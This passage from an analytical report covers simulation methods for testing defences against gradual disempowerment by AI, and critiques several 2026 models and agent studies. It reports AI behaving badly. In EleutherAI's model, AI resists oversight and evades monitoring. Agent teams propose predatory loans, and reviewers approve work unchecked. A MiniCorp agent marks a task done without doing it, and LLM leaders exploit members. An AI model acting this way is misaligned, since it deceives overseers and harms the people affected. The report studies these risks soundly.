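Without coupling, A has no effect on the delegated share and B is clearly better, but with coupling A is slightly better. This is because B slows only the steady 5% handover, while lost skill becomes the larger cause of delegation over time. In the fifth year under B, the steady part contributes 2.5% and lost skill contributes 11.9%, so staff hand over 14.4% of their remaining decisions. Under A, the steady part is still 5%, but staff have kept more of their skill, so lost skill contributes only 6.4% and the total is 11.4%.

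This reversal is fragile. After four years B is still ahead, with a delegated share of 0.551 against 0.558. At five years the two defences change places when k is about 0.44, so a designer who tried only k = 0 and k = 0.4 would miss the reversal. The final gap of 0.008 is also too small to base a choice on. It is safer to conclude that coupling makes compulsory practice, which is otherwise useless, about as good a defence as the approval rule.

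Which option does better also depends on the outcome measured. If the designer measured review skill instead, A would do better even without coupling, with 0.84 after five years against 0.72 under B. One year of records on delegation would fit any value of k equally well, so those records alone could not be used to estimate k.

### Running every combination, or a balanced fraction

In the example, the coupling, defence A and defence B can each be included or left out, which gives the eight combinations in the table. Running every combination is called a full factorial design. It lets the designer see interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, compulsory practice lowers D by 0.061 in the coupled company but has no effect in the uncoupled one.

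The two defences also interact slightly. In the coupled company, A alone lowers D by 0.061 and B alone by 0.053, a sum of 0.114, but together they lower it by 0.120. Such comparisons depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki show this with a risk score that flattens out near its limits, so two factors that strengthen each other inside the formula may not do so in the score. Similarly, a delegated share already at 0.95 can't rise much further, so a strong link could look weak there.

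Averaged across all eight runs, B lowers D by 0.06 and A lowers it by 0.03. Reporting only these averages would favour B and leave out the reversal, which is the most important result. The designer should therefore report the defences' results separately for each important setting of the links.

The number of combinations in a full design, which tests every one, grows quickly. The company's coupling table has seven links, and adding two defences gives nine settings, each on or off. That makes 512 combinations, and each needs many runs to average out chance. An equation model can do this in seconds, but simulating a company of language-model agents hundreds of thousands of times might be too expensive.

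A balanced fraction of the full design uses fewer runs while still including each setting, and each pair of settings, equally often. For the two-equation example, four runs are enough: the coupling alone, A alone, B alone, and all three together. In these four runs, D averages 0.510 with B and 0.603 without it, so B seems to lower D by 0.09, although the full design gives 0.06. The estimates differ because the four-run estimate combines B's effect with the interaction between A and the coupling, and the two cannot be separated using these four results alone.

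A small fraction is therefore poorly suited to finding interactions. For nine choices, a well-chosen set of 128 of the 512 combinations can separate the effects of each choice and each interaction between two choices, if interactions among four or more are negligible. The designer can then run the two or three links that matter most at several strengths, which would reveal the switch near k = 0.44.

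### Scenarios where nothing goes wrong

Some scenarios in the suite should contain no disempowerment, so that testers can see the drawbacks of a defence when it isn't needed. In the two-equation example, the designer can do this by setting both the 0.15 and the 0.05 to zero. Skill then stays at 1 and the delegated share at 0.4 with or without defences, so A and B look harmless, but only because the model has no variable for their drawbacks.

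The designer has to include the drawbacks of the defences in the simulation. Suppose compulsory practice takes each of ten reviewers two days a month, and the approval rule delays 100 purchases a month by three days. In a quiet scenario, where nothing fails, the company pays for 240 working days a year and gets nothing back, and its suppliers wait for their orders. Reviewers may also reject good recommendations. These drawbacks can affect the defence itself, so the suite could include a competitor that has no approval rule and wins customers by delivering faster.

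In another useful scenario, people delegate a lot to AI without losing influence. The simulated company might delegate 80% of its purchases while its staff keep practising the work, find planted errors and can cancel any contract. If the main outcome measure counts this company as a failure, the measure is wrong and the designer should fix it before testing any defence.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. The two-equation example can test the effect of a stall by ending the steady 5% handover after year two, as if no better AI systems arrived. Without coupling, D stops at 0.459. With k = 0.5, it still climbs to 0.607 by year five, because staff who have already lost skill keep handing over more. A pause in AI progress would therefore not rescue this company unless the company also rebuilt its staff's skill.

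### Starting from the failure

Designers easily imagine the failures that their defence can stop and overlook the others. A reverse stress test counters this habit by starting with a failure and searching for what could cause it. Banks use such tests to find out what could ruin them.

People can also do the search by hand. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes a related procedure for an AI system that helps air traffic controllers schedule a runway. In its example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. For each way the exchange between people and machine could fail, analysts trace the causes and effects on a diagram of the activity. The paper offers no fixed method for this, because the tracing depends on the system.

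In an equation model, a program can search for the conditions that cause failure. Suppose the company counts as a failure if D reaches 0.6 after five years. With no defence, a coupling of about 0.23 is enough to cause failure. The threshold rises to about 0.44 with either A or B alone, and to about 0.85 with both. If staff had lost a tenth of their skill, couplings of these strengths would lead them to hand over an extra 2.3%, 4.4% or 8.5% of their remaining decisions each year. A manager can judge whether 8.5% is plausible much more easily than whether the company will be disempowered.

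The search should look for several routes to the same failure. Without any coupling, D also reaches 0.6 if the steady handover is about 7.8% a year instead of 5%. Compulsory practice does not help on this route, but the approval rule doubles the handover the company can withstand, provided it still halves the handover rate. A designer who had found only the route through lost skill might have decided that either defence would be enough.

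A program can search only among the causes in the model. It would miss a change the supplier had made to the AI system to favour certain products, because the two equations contain no supplier. It therefore makes sense to combine the automatic search with tracing by people who know the business. They can suggest causes to add to the model before the program searches again.

### Building the answer into the model

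Some design mistakes decide the result before the first run, most obviously a coupling table in which every link makes things worse. In Sahoo's account, misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces misaligned economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and so misaligns culture further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* likewise describes human agency decaying at the same time in three coupled systems. These warnings may be reasonable, but a simulation containing only such links would produce decline even if the warnings were wrong.

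The two-equation example has the same fault. D can only rise and S can only fall, so given enough time the company delegates almost everything, whatever defence it uses. The example can be used to compare how fast different companies decline, but not to show that a defence prevents decline. One repair is to let staff take back a tenth of the delegated decisions each year. Without coupling, D then settles at one third, below where it started. With k = 0.5, D still ends up near 0.85, because nothing in the equations lets skill recover. A fair test would also need a link for relearning, based on evidence of how quickly people relearn.

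A model can go wrong in a less visible way if its actors never adapt. Besides restructuring to stay below thresholds, the companies that Paz describes spread an AI system's functions across jurisdictions or replace a regulated practice with another that does the same job. In the two-equation example, the approval rule works equally well every year, which assumes that managers never learn to split orders. If they do learn, and the steady handover under the rule rises from 2.5% in the first year to 4.5% in the fifth, D without coupling reaches 0.498 instead of 0.471, and the rule loses about two fifths of its benefit. Staff can also adapt in the other direction, for instance by refusing to use a system after a serious error, so the designer shouldn't limit learning to actors who want to evade the rule.

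Another mistake is to model a defence as directly removing the harm. If the code for an approval rule halves the number of bad purchases, the simulation will show that approval rules halve bad purchases. Defence B in the example comes close to this mistake because it directly slows the growth of the share that the test measures. Its benefit without coupling therefore restates an assumption, and the model adds information only by showing how coupling erodes that benefit.

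*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests a solution by separating the chance that an AI system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. An approval rule affects the second. Suppose the AI system recommends 1,000 purchases, of which 20 are bad, and reviewers have time to read 400 chosen at random. If they recognise 70% of the bad ones they read, they stop 5.6 of the 20 on average, or 28%. If the company doubles its purchases without hiring more reviewers, they still stop 5.6, but out of 40 bad purchases, or 14%. Modelled this way, the rule's effect depends on the reviewers' workload and skill, and can be smaller than its designer hoped.

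Assumptions can also rule out a defence in advance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that detection cannot work against irreversible harm from AI agents, but the proof explicitly relies on an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The axiom is reasonable for an AI system that can move money in milliseconds without asking anyone. It would be false for a company whose contracts become binding only after an employee has read and signed them, so the proof would give that company no reason to reject detection.

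Choosing scenarios is as risky as choosing thresholds if it is done after seeing the results. In the two-equation example, a supporter of compulsory practice could publish the run with k = 0.5 over five years, and a supporter of the approval rule could publish k = 0.4, or stop after four years. Each choice looks reasonable on its own. The list of scenarios and the range of each link therefore belong in the same advance document as the thresholds, and the designer should report every scenario. Letting a critic of the favoured defence write some of the scenarios also helps.

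Reverse stress tests need separate treatment because they look for scenarios in which a defence fails. If the designer searches hard for failures of defence A but only briefly for failures of defence B, then adds the scenarios found to the main suite, A will look worse merely because the search was uneven. The designer should search equally hard against every defence and report the resulting failures separately from the main ranking. A newly discovered scenario can join the main suite in the next round, when every defence is tested against it.

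## What equation models have found about defences

Published equation models work like the two-equation example, but they track more quantities, and some of their numbers come from data. Three models from 2026 each cover a different part of the problem: oversight of AI development, loss of human skill, and loss of income from work. All three include something that could serve as a defence, but none directly measures people's ability to shape, contest and reverse decisions.

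### Oversight of AI development

EleutherAI, an AI research group, modelled what happens as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Some of this work is cooperative and helps make later systems easier to oversee and correct. The rest is uncooperative and tends to produce systems that resist oversight and pass that tendency on to their successors. EleutherAI doesn't present this as a model of disempowerment but suggests that it could be adapted into one.

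The main quantity is U, the uncooperative share of AI labour. The model also tracks human labour relative to AI labour, the misbehaviour that developers have documented, the part they have fixed, and the ways in which misbehaviour can escape notice. It measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years. Leaving out human labour, which matters less and less as AI labour grows, the central equations are:

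change in U = 1.75 × (uncooperative fraction of new AI work − U)

uncooperative fraction = (1 − R) × (L × (1 − U) + P × U) ÷ total new work

L is leakage, the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI. P is how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI, and R is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed.

In the central setting, U starts at 5%, L is 0.062 and P is 1. U eventually settles near 25%. At that level, cooperative labour leaks 0.062 × 0.75 = 0.047 and uncooperative labour reproduces 0.25, for a total of 0.297. Developers intercept about 19% of this, leaving 0.241. They discard some of what they intercept, so total new work is about 0.96. U stays near 25% because 0.241 ÷ 0.96 is also about 25%.

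EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk and calls that line somewhat arbitrary. It reports how far each of four things would have to change, with everything else held at its central value, to bring U below the line:

| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the estimate |
| Propagation of uncooperative AI | About 30% weaker |
| Monitoring effort | About 3 times greater |
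| Speed of fixing known misbehaviour | About 6 times faster |

EleutherAI treats leakage and propagation mainly as uncertain facts about the world, so the defences are monitoring and faster fixing. Developers can fix only what they have noticed, so even extremely fast fixing leaves U at about 8%. Reducing the initial uncooperative share or the leakage from human developers doesn't keep U below 10%, because the model later converges to the same outcome.

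These results depend heavily on what counts as uncooperative. The calibration assumes that all observed misbehaviour can propagate to later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, U ends near 1.5% without any extra defence. The model also assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evading detection as cooperative AI is at monitoring, and EleutherAI says it has no strong reason for choosing 2 over 10.

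EleutherAI found support for one of the model's predictions, that newer audits will reveal more misbehaviour in the same AI system. In the AI company Anthropic's reports on its models, the misbehaviour score of an unchanged model tends to rise when Anthropic uses a newer version of the auditing tool. This support is weak because almost any model in which auditing improves would make the same prediction. Anthropic also changed the AI systems that judge the results, so stricter marking could explain the rise. The finding provides little evidence about leakage or propagation, which largely determine whether U ends at 25% or 5%.

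Anyone adapting the model to disempowerment would also have to change what counts as success, because a world in which cooperative AI systems make every decision and people cannot reverse any of them would pass the 10% test. Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so people's share of the work shrinks towards zero in every run, including the safe ones.

### Human skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loop between delegation and skill that the company example used. They add relearning, which that example lacked, and social pressure to delegate. Human capability H and the delegation rate D both run from 0 to 1, and K is the capability of the AI. With the baseline values in the paper's supplement, the equations are:

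change in H = 0.05 × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − 0.03 × H × D

change in D = 0.5 × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + 0.5 × D² × (1 − D)

In the model, people learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when other people delegate. Better AI can leave people much less capable because it makes them delegate more, which is the paradox in the title.

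To find out when this happens, Park and colleagues built an agent-based version with 100 simulated people, random variation and occasional AI failures. They ran it 50 times for each value of K, with 200 steps per run. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80. It then fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85, where the decline is steepest.

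The main defence they tested is a rule that people must do a fixed fraction of tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, the results were:

| Compulsory practice | Final capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% of tasks | 0.218 |
| 20% of tasks | 0.305 |
| 30% of tasks | 0.418 |
| 40% of tasks | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise, correctly, that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability than no practice. But the simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8 and still lost more than half of it, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that a 20% rule preserves most human capability. Only the 40% rule reaches the paper's resilience threshold of 0.5.

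In the model, making the AI unavailable in 25% of steps also raised final capability from 0.127 to 0.346. These failures help because they force people to practise, but the equations leave out the harm a failure could do. A hospital would need to account for that harm before deciding to make its AI less reliable.

The threshold of 0.85 is less firmly established than the paper suggests. In the main text, Park and colleagues say that the equations alone lose their high-skill state only at K = 1, and that random variation makes the agent-based version tip at a lower K. Their supplement instead reports a threshold near 0.85 for both versions. The starting point probably explains part of the difference. The simulated people begin with H at 0.8 and D at 0.1. From there, the printed equations, with no randomness, keep people skilled at K = 0.7 but lead to collapse at K = 0.8. People who start with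 nearly full skill and little delegation stay skilled at both values. The threshold therefore depends on people's initial skill and reliance as well as on the AI.

The simulations also use a parameter called scope, the fraction of tasks that the AI can do, which Park and colleagues set at 0.7. They use it to explain why calculators haven't destroyed people's general abilities. Calculators are excellent at what they do, but they do very few tasks. Scope doesn't appear in the printed equations, so anyone who wants to reproduce the threshold needs the published code.

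The claim that dependence is practically irreversible has a similar problem. The paper gives the recovery time as 77.8 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another, and refers to centuries in its discussion. Under the capability equation, with the baseline values above and the AI removed, H takes about 92 steps to rise from zero to 0.5. Under full delegation, people lose half their capability in about 23 steps. Relearning therefore takes about four times as long as forgetting, which is serious but far from permanent. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they have no reason to stop delegating while the AI is available and better than they are. A defence against lasting dependence would have to change that incentive, and offering training might not be enough.

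### Income and the speed of policy

A society could keep its people skilled and still leave them with little economic influence. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models this possibility as a stress test of the US economy. The main quantity is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, which starts at 56%. In words, the equation is:

change in labour share = − (AI adoption × direct replacement of workers) − 0.3 × shortfall in demand + new work for people

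Workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners of capital do, so spending weakens when AI replaces workers. Firms with disappointing sales then cut costs by automating more, which weakens spending further. New kinds of human work slow the decline and can reverse it, much as they did in past waves of automation.

Chen compares three growth rates of AI capability. At 5% a year, the labour share declines slowly. At 20%, the rapid scenario, it falls substantially within a decade, and consumption drops by 5–12% (the 2007–2009 financial crisis reduced US consumption by 5%). At 40%, the labour share collapses.

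The defence is a transfer of income from capital to workers, and Chen varies its size and how long the government takes to introduce it. In the rapid scenario, transfers of about 10% of output that begin after half a year keep the labour share above 40%. With transfers of about 3% of output and a delay of more than two years, the labour share declines by over 40%. The paper describes the labour share collapsing towards zero with no policy, but elsewhere it gives the decline in the rapid scenario as 20–40%. This discrepancy makes it hard to say how much either policy achieves.

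The benefit of acting early is also largely an assumption. Chen defines the depth of the crisis as proportional to the fall in the labour share minus the transfers that have arrived so far, so larger and earlier transfers reduce the crisis by definition. The model omits the possibility, raised by Kulveit and colleagues, that a state gains leverage over the people it supports.

Chen's estimates of real policy delays are more useful to someone designing a defence. Existing unemployment insurance can respond within half a year, but a new transfer programme takes one to three years, and retraining takes three to ten. If these estimates are right, the successful policy in the simulation would need to be in place before the crisis begins.

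Readers can also check some of the paper's claims by hand. Chen gives a formula for the rate of AI growth above which the decline becomes explosive. With the paper's own values and no new work for people, the result is:

(1 − 0.3 × 0.85) ÷ (0.3 × 0.85) × 0.15 = 0.44

New human work raises the threshold further. Chen calls the 40% scenario explosive, although 40% is below the 44% threshold. Either the formula or the description must be wrong, and a designer shouldn't use the threshold to set a policy until someone resolves this.

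### Varying the parameters

Sensitivity analysis means rerunning a model with different parameter values to see which ones change the conclusion. The simplest method is to change one value at a time. Park and colleagues did this and found that their threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.93, although they note that these figures come from an earlier set of baseline values. EleutherAI used the same method for its table of rescues.

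Results from changing one parameter at a time are easy to understand, but they miss the effects of combined changes. According to EleutherAI, monitoring has to triple if nothing else changes. Solving its equations for the long run shows that doubling it is enough if leakage is also about a fifth lower than estimated. A second change can also cancel the benefit of the first. Halving leakage brings U only just below 10%, and U rises above 10% again if uncooperative AI propagates 10% better than cooperative AI instead of equally well. A developer who relied on the one-at-a-time results could spend too much on monitoring or trust a very thin margin.

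It is therefore better to vary many parameters together. EleutherAI drew random values for seven parameters, and U stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. Chen sampled all the parameters in 2,000 draws. In the median draw, new human work absorbed the workers whom AI displaced, but in about 14% of draws demand fell short by more than 30%. From the main scenarios alone, a reader might think that Chen's model usually ends in crisis and that failure is certain in EleutherAI's.

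Both percentages depend on the ranges the modeller chose and on how often the program drew from each part of them, so neither is the probability of a real-world outcome. For example, EleutherAI reserved 18% of its draws for leakage rates above 0.22, more than three times its central estimate, so that the sample would include worlds where alignment is very hard. If it had reserved 5%, more runs would probably have stayed safe. Chen compares the 14% with the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade, which makes the figure easy to mistake for a forecast.

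To test defences, the designer should also run every draw with and without each defence. The main defence results in these three studies come from much narrower settings. EleutherAI varied monitoring and fixing around its central values, Park and colleagues tested compulsory practice at K = 0.9, and Chen varied transfers within the rapid scenario. These results show that a defence can help in one imagined world, but not how often it would help across all the worlds the modeller considers plausible, or how often another defence would do better.

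### Finding where a defence fails

If the approval rule fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated companies, a manager still can't tell whether it would fail in theirs. Scenario discovery is a way to identify the conditions under which a defence fails. The designer samples many combinations of conditions, labels each run as a success or a failure, and uses a program to find ranges of a few conditions that contain most of the failures. The program might find, for example, that the rule usually fails when purchases grow by more than 30% a year and the number of reviewers stays the same, both of which a manager can check.

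Coverage and density measure how good such a description is. Coverage is the fraction of all failures that fit the description, and density is the fraction of the runs fitting it that are failures. A broad description has high coverage but may include many successes, while a narrow one has high density but may miss many failures.

None of the three studies reports a full search of this kind. EleutherAI comes closest with an interactive map of which parameter combinations lead to which outcomes. In its random draws, it also tested a simple warning sign, which is that observed misbehaviour is above today's level when AI labour first equals human labour. Of all runs, 65% exceed the 10% line. The share is 71% among runs with the warning sign and 40% among those without it. These figures imply that the sign appears in about 81% of all runs and in about 88% of those that exceed the line.

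The coverage alone doesn't show that the warning sign is useful, because a rule that raised the alarm in every run would cover 100% of failures. That rule would have a density of 65%, and the warning sign improves on it by only six percentage points. If developers wait until AI labour is five times human labour, the density rises to 78% and the coverage to about 93%, but they have less time to act. EleutherAI also found that every good run has a bad run whose observed misbehaviour looks almost the same, so a clean record can't prove that a path is safe.

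A warning sign is also different from a condition that someone can check before adopting a defence. A developer choosing between monitoring and faster fixing would want to know, for example, whether monitoring fails mainly when leakage is high. To find such a condition, the designer would have to run the search separately for each defence, then test the description on new runs, because a pattern in the original runs may be due to chance. Even then, the search covers only the ranges the designer sampled.

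### When the equations themselves are wrong

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the equations. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the equations are right, including which quantities they track and which links they leave out. Sampling a million sets of numbers can reduce parameter uncertainty, but it doesn't reduce structural uncertainty.

EleutherAI's main model assumes that leakage and propagation stay constant over time. In an extension that let both vary, the fraction of safe runs fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the variation. A temporary change for the worse could push a run into lasting trouble, while an equally large change for the better didn't make it much safer. Trying more constant values in the main model could not have revealed this.

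Leaving a quantity out of a model can change which defences appear to work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors who increasingly rely on similar AI systems. They prove that in a class of models where human skill is fixed, the market can leave heavy reliance as easily as it entered. If skill instead declines with disuse, leaving becomes harder because people's own judgement is no longer a good alternative. A designer using a model with fixed skill could vary every parameter and still wrongly conclude that banning the AI systems later would work as well as restricting them now.

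A good fit to data often doesn't show which model structure is right. Park and colleagues fitted their capability equation and three simpler curves to the average mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in seven international surveys from 2003 to 2022. Their equation fitted best, but a smooth S-shaped decline came so close that seven scores can't reliably distinguish the two. They imply very different futures, because only Park and colleagues' equations include a sudden collapse. Park and colleagues also fitted scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of delegation. That fit doesn't use the delegation equation, which the collapse threshold depends on. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold.

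One response is to give every disputed mechanism a switch, like the coupling strength k in the company example. Chen's model partly allows this. If the modeller turns off the feedback from weak demand, slows adoption and ignores how much spending comes from high earners, the results approach those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will have a modest effect on GDP, about 0.7–1.6% over a decade. This comparison shows which mechanisms produce the crisis in the model, but not whether they operate in the real economy. Some alternatives can't be represented by a switch, so the designer has to build a second model and test the same defences in it.

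### What the models agree on

In all three models, a decline can feed on itself and overwhelm a weak defence. Doubling monitoring isn't enough in EleutherAI's central setting, 10% practice barely helps at K = 0.9, and small, late transfers don't prevent a crisis in Chen's rapid scenario. Every modeller included a feedback loop that can produce such a decline, so these aren't three independent findings. Their agreement shows that the argument for gradual disempowerment is coherent in several settings, but not that the loops are strong enough in reality to cause it.

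More defence is also better in all of these models, and this result follows even more directly from what they leave out. EleutherAI assumes that developers never suppress cooperative work by mistake. Park and colleagues mention that practice reduces productivity but leave the loss out of their equations, and Chen's equations include no economic cost of raising the money for transfers. Without these drawbacks, the largest policy is always the best. People in these models also don't strike, vote for new rules or refuse to use AI when they see what is happening, which is the kind of omission Jedlička criticises.

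Where the models disagree, the choice of defence can depend on which model's structure is right. For example, a government might be able to afford an intensive programme for two years but not permanently. In EleutherAI's central setting, the long-run outcome doesn't depend on the starting point, so temporary extra monitoring would only delay the return to 25%. In Park and colleagues' equations, a temporary programme could have a permanent effect. At K = 0.85, people who reach a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks keep their skills after the programme ends, while people who start at 0.8 and delegate 10% lose nearly all of theirs.

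The government might learn which model's account applies to its own workers by running a trial, but not by varying either model's parameters around its central setting. A few offices could suspend most AI use until staff had regained their skills, then restore full access. The government could then track whether delegation gradually returned to its old level over the following year.

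## What simulated organisations of AI agents have found, and how stable the findings are

Unlike equation models, simulations with language-model agents can show responses that nobody wrote into them. Several teams ran such simulations in 2026. The experiments described here address narrow questions, such as whether AI agents correct one another and whether the right to leave keeps leaders honest. None measured whether people keep the ability to shape, contest and reverse decisions, and most of the simulated organisations contain no people.

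### The parts of a simulated organisation

In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online retailer. Each agent is a language model with a role, such as chief executive, supply lead or quality engineer. A role consists of the business data the agent is responsible for and the kinds of decision it may propose. The agents work out the rest themselves. For example, the quality engineer can detect a faulty batch, but only the supply lead can put it on hold, so the two have to talk.

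A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to add a record of earlier events to each prompt. The record can be a full message history, a summary or a table. MiniCorp also returns unfinished tasks to each agent's queue, and 58% of its 30,248 work items were carried over from the previous week.

The agents can act only by choosing actions from a fixed catalogue, because a program can't carry out an instruction like "be more careful with suppliers". They set inputs such as prices and advertising budgets, and the simulated market calculates sales and profits. An agent therefore can't just declare that the company did well. The catalogue also limits which loopholes an agent can find. In the purchasing company, managers could split a large order only if the program let them submit several orders for the same item.

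Message rules determine who can contact whom. MiniCorp's agents use email and chat, and the chief executive accepts or rejects their proposals. Outside the firm, simulated customers search for products, click on listings and sometimes buy, while rival sellers adjust their prices and advertising. The agents never see the numbers that set customers' tastes and have to infer them from sales.

The clock moves one week at a time. Approved decisions take effect the following week, which stops the company from seeing a bad result and revising the decision that caused it. A week normally ends when every agent is idle and no messages are waiting, so a slow computer doesn't change the order of events.

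### Teams of agents that behave well alone

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams of agents running the same language model. Ten were consultancy briefs based on conduct that US authorities had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers ran each brief 15 times and each programming task 50 times. They scored the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, defined as adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In the programming tasks, ethics meant recommending little misinformation and missing few cases of sepsis.

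Across the 12 tasks, teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In one brief, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues give the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 and 0.35.

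The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, dropped concerns that their instructions didn't mention. When one agent objected, others sometimes ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the programming teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

Refusals receive a perfect ethics score, and single agents refuse more often, so refusals could have produced the gap in ethics scores. Excluding refusals reduced the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found a gap, but it was smaller than the AI grader's (0.34 versus 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1).

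The result is much less stable across language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy briefs and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap because its single agents also scored badly. By contrast, the organisation chart made little difference across 90 sampled teams.

These agents represent AI systems, so the experiment doesn't depend on their resembling people. A consultancy that deployed Opus 4.1 in the same way would be running nearly the same system. The experiment's main comparisons don't test a defence. The paper mentions in its introduction that simple review failed to close the gap, but it leaves remedies to future work. That failure still gives the purchasing company reason to be wary of saving money by having a second AI agent do the reviewing.

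### Checking a simulated market against real ones

Zeng and colleagues tested whether MiniCorp's market responds to business decisions as real markets do. They changed one thing, compared the result with a control run from the same starting state, and looked for published findings of the same kind:

| Change | Simulated response | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Price up or down by 10% | Sales moved about 3% for each 1% change in price | Similar direction and size |
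| 20% discount for four weeks | Sales rose 71% during the discount, and stayed 31% higher for four weeks and 11% higher for six more | Past demand can bring later customers |
| No stock for two weeks | Sales were still 36% lower in week 26 | Stockouts can reduce later demand |
| More advertising | Sales through adverts rose 23–32%, and the gain in other sales grew from 0.5% to 5.8% | Amazon tells sellers that sales and adverts affect search visibility |

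This is more checking than many simulations receive, but only the price test compares the size of an effect. The other tests compare the direction of effects and the order of events, and the program partly guarantees both. For example, the program's search engine ranks products partly by recent sales, so a product that has been out of stock is bound to lose some visibility. The tests still have some value because Zeng and colleagues didn't tune how long such effects last. They acknowledge that they haven't yet repeated the tests in independently generated markets.

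None of these four tests concerns the agents, for which the evidence is thinner. In one comparison, a firm whose leaders were told to tolerate early advertising losses made $1,913 in gross profit after advertising over 26 weeks, while a firm without those instructions lost $7. Each firm was run only once, so nobody can tell how often the instructions would help. In another experiment, the firm faced ten business problems, twice each. It took the right action in 11 of the 20 runs and part of the right action in four.

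MiniCorp tests no defence against disempowerment, and its agents represent AI systems running a company. However, one incident is relevant to choosing an outcome measure. The supply lead asked the demand lead to pause 19 listings for products that had run out. The demand lead replied with detailed data and marked the task as complete, but did not pause any of the listings. A measure that counted answered requests would have recorded this as a success.

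### Leaders whom members can leave

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies whether the threat of leaving restrains those who hold power. In its game, an agent can stay independent or join a group, whose members split a fixed cost but let a leader decide for them. The leader can exploit members for private gain, and an exploited member may notice and leave.

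Large groups are cheap to belong to, but their leaders have less to lose from any one departure. In a group of m people, keeping one member saves the leader cost ÷ (m × (m − 1)). If the cost is 10, that is 5 in a group of two and only 0.24 in a group of seven. The threat of one member leaving deters exploitation only if:

m × (m − 1) ≤ (a × cost × s) ÷ (g × (1 − s))

Here a is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves, g is the leader's gain per round from exploiting one member, and s is the chance that the game lasts until members can next leave.

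An example with invented values shows how much the size of the largest safe group depends on the length of the commitment. Suppose the cost is 10, a is 0.5, g is 1, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another. If members can leave after every round, s is 0.9, the right-hand side is 45, and groups of up to seven are safe. If members must stay for five rounds, s falls to 0.59, the right-hand side to 7.2, and the largest safe group to three. Suppose also that each member loses 7 per round by giving up control, so that joining pays only in a group of at least four. Groups of four to seven are then both attractive and safe if members can leave after every round, but no group is both if they must stay for five.

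Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran five matched pairs of simulations with 30 language-model agents each. Several centres of authority repeatedly formed, but they kept changing. Agents gathered in larger groups to share costs, their leaders exploited them, members left, and new groups appeared. GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol were about equally willing to lead, but Sol started exploiting members more often in the same situations.

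The agents stand for AI systems that make decisions on someone's behalf. The right to leave is a possible defence, and the formula predicts when it should work. But the simulations' main results come from agents that already have this right. To measure its effect, a designer would have to run the same 30 agents with and without it, or with commitments of different lengths.

### The same agents under different rules

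Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, did vary the rules while holding preferences fixed. Each market had four buyers, who valued a unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Chupilkin compared five trading rules using four language models, with ten markets of five periods for each combination. Three of the rules achieved these percentages of the possible gain:

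| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program matches sealed bids | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Agents accept or post offers in turn | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The other two rules averaged about 66%, but buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them.

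This is the right design for testing a defence, although Chupilkin used it to test market efficiency. Testing only one model could mislead a designer, because random pairing did far better than offers in turn with Gemini but worse with the other three models. Chupilkin warns against treating the figures as facts about human markets, so the agents are best understood as AI traders.

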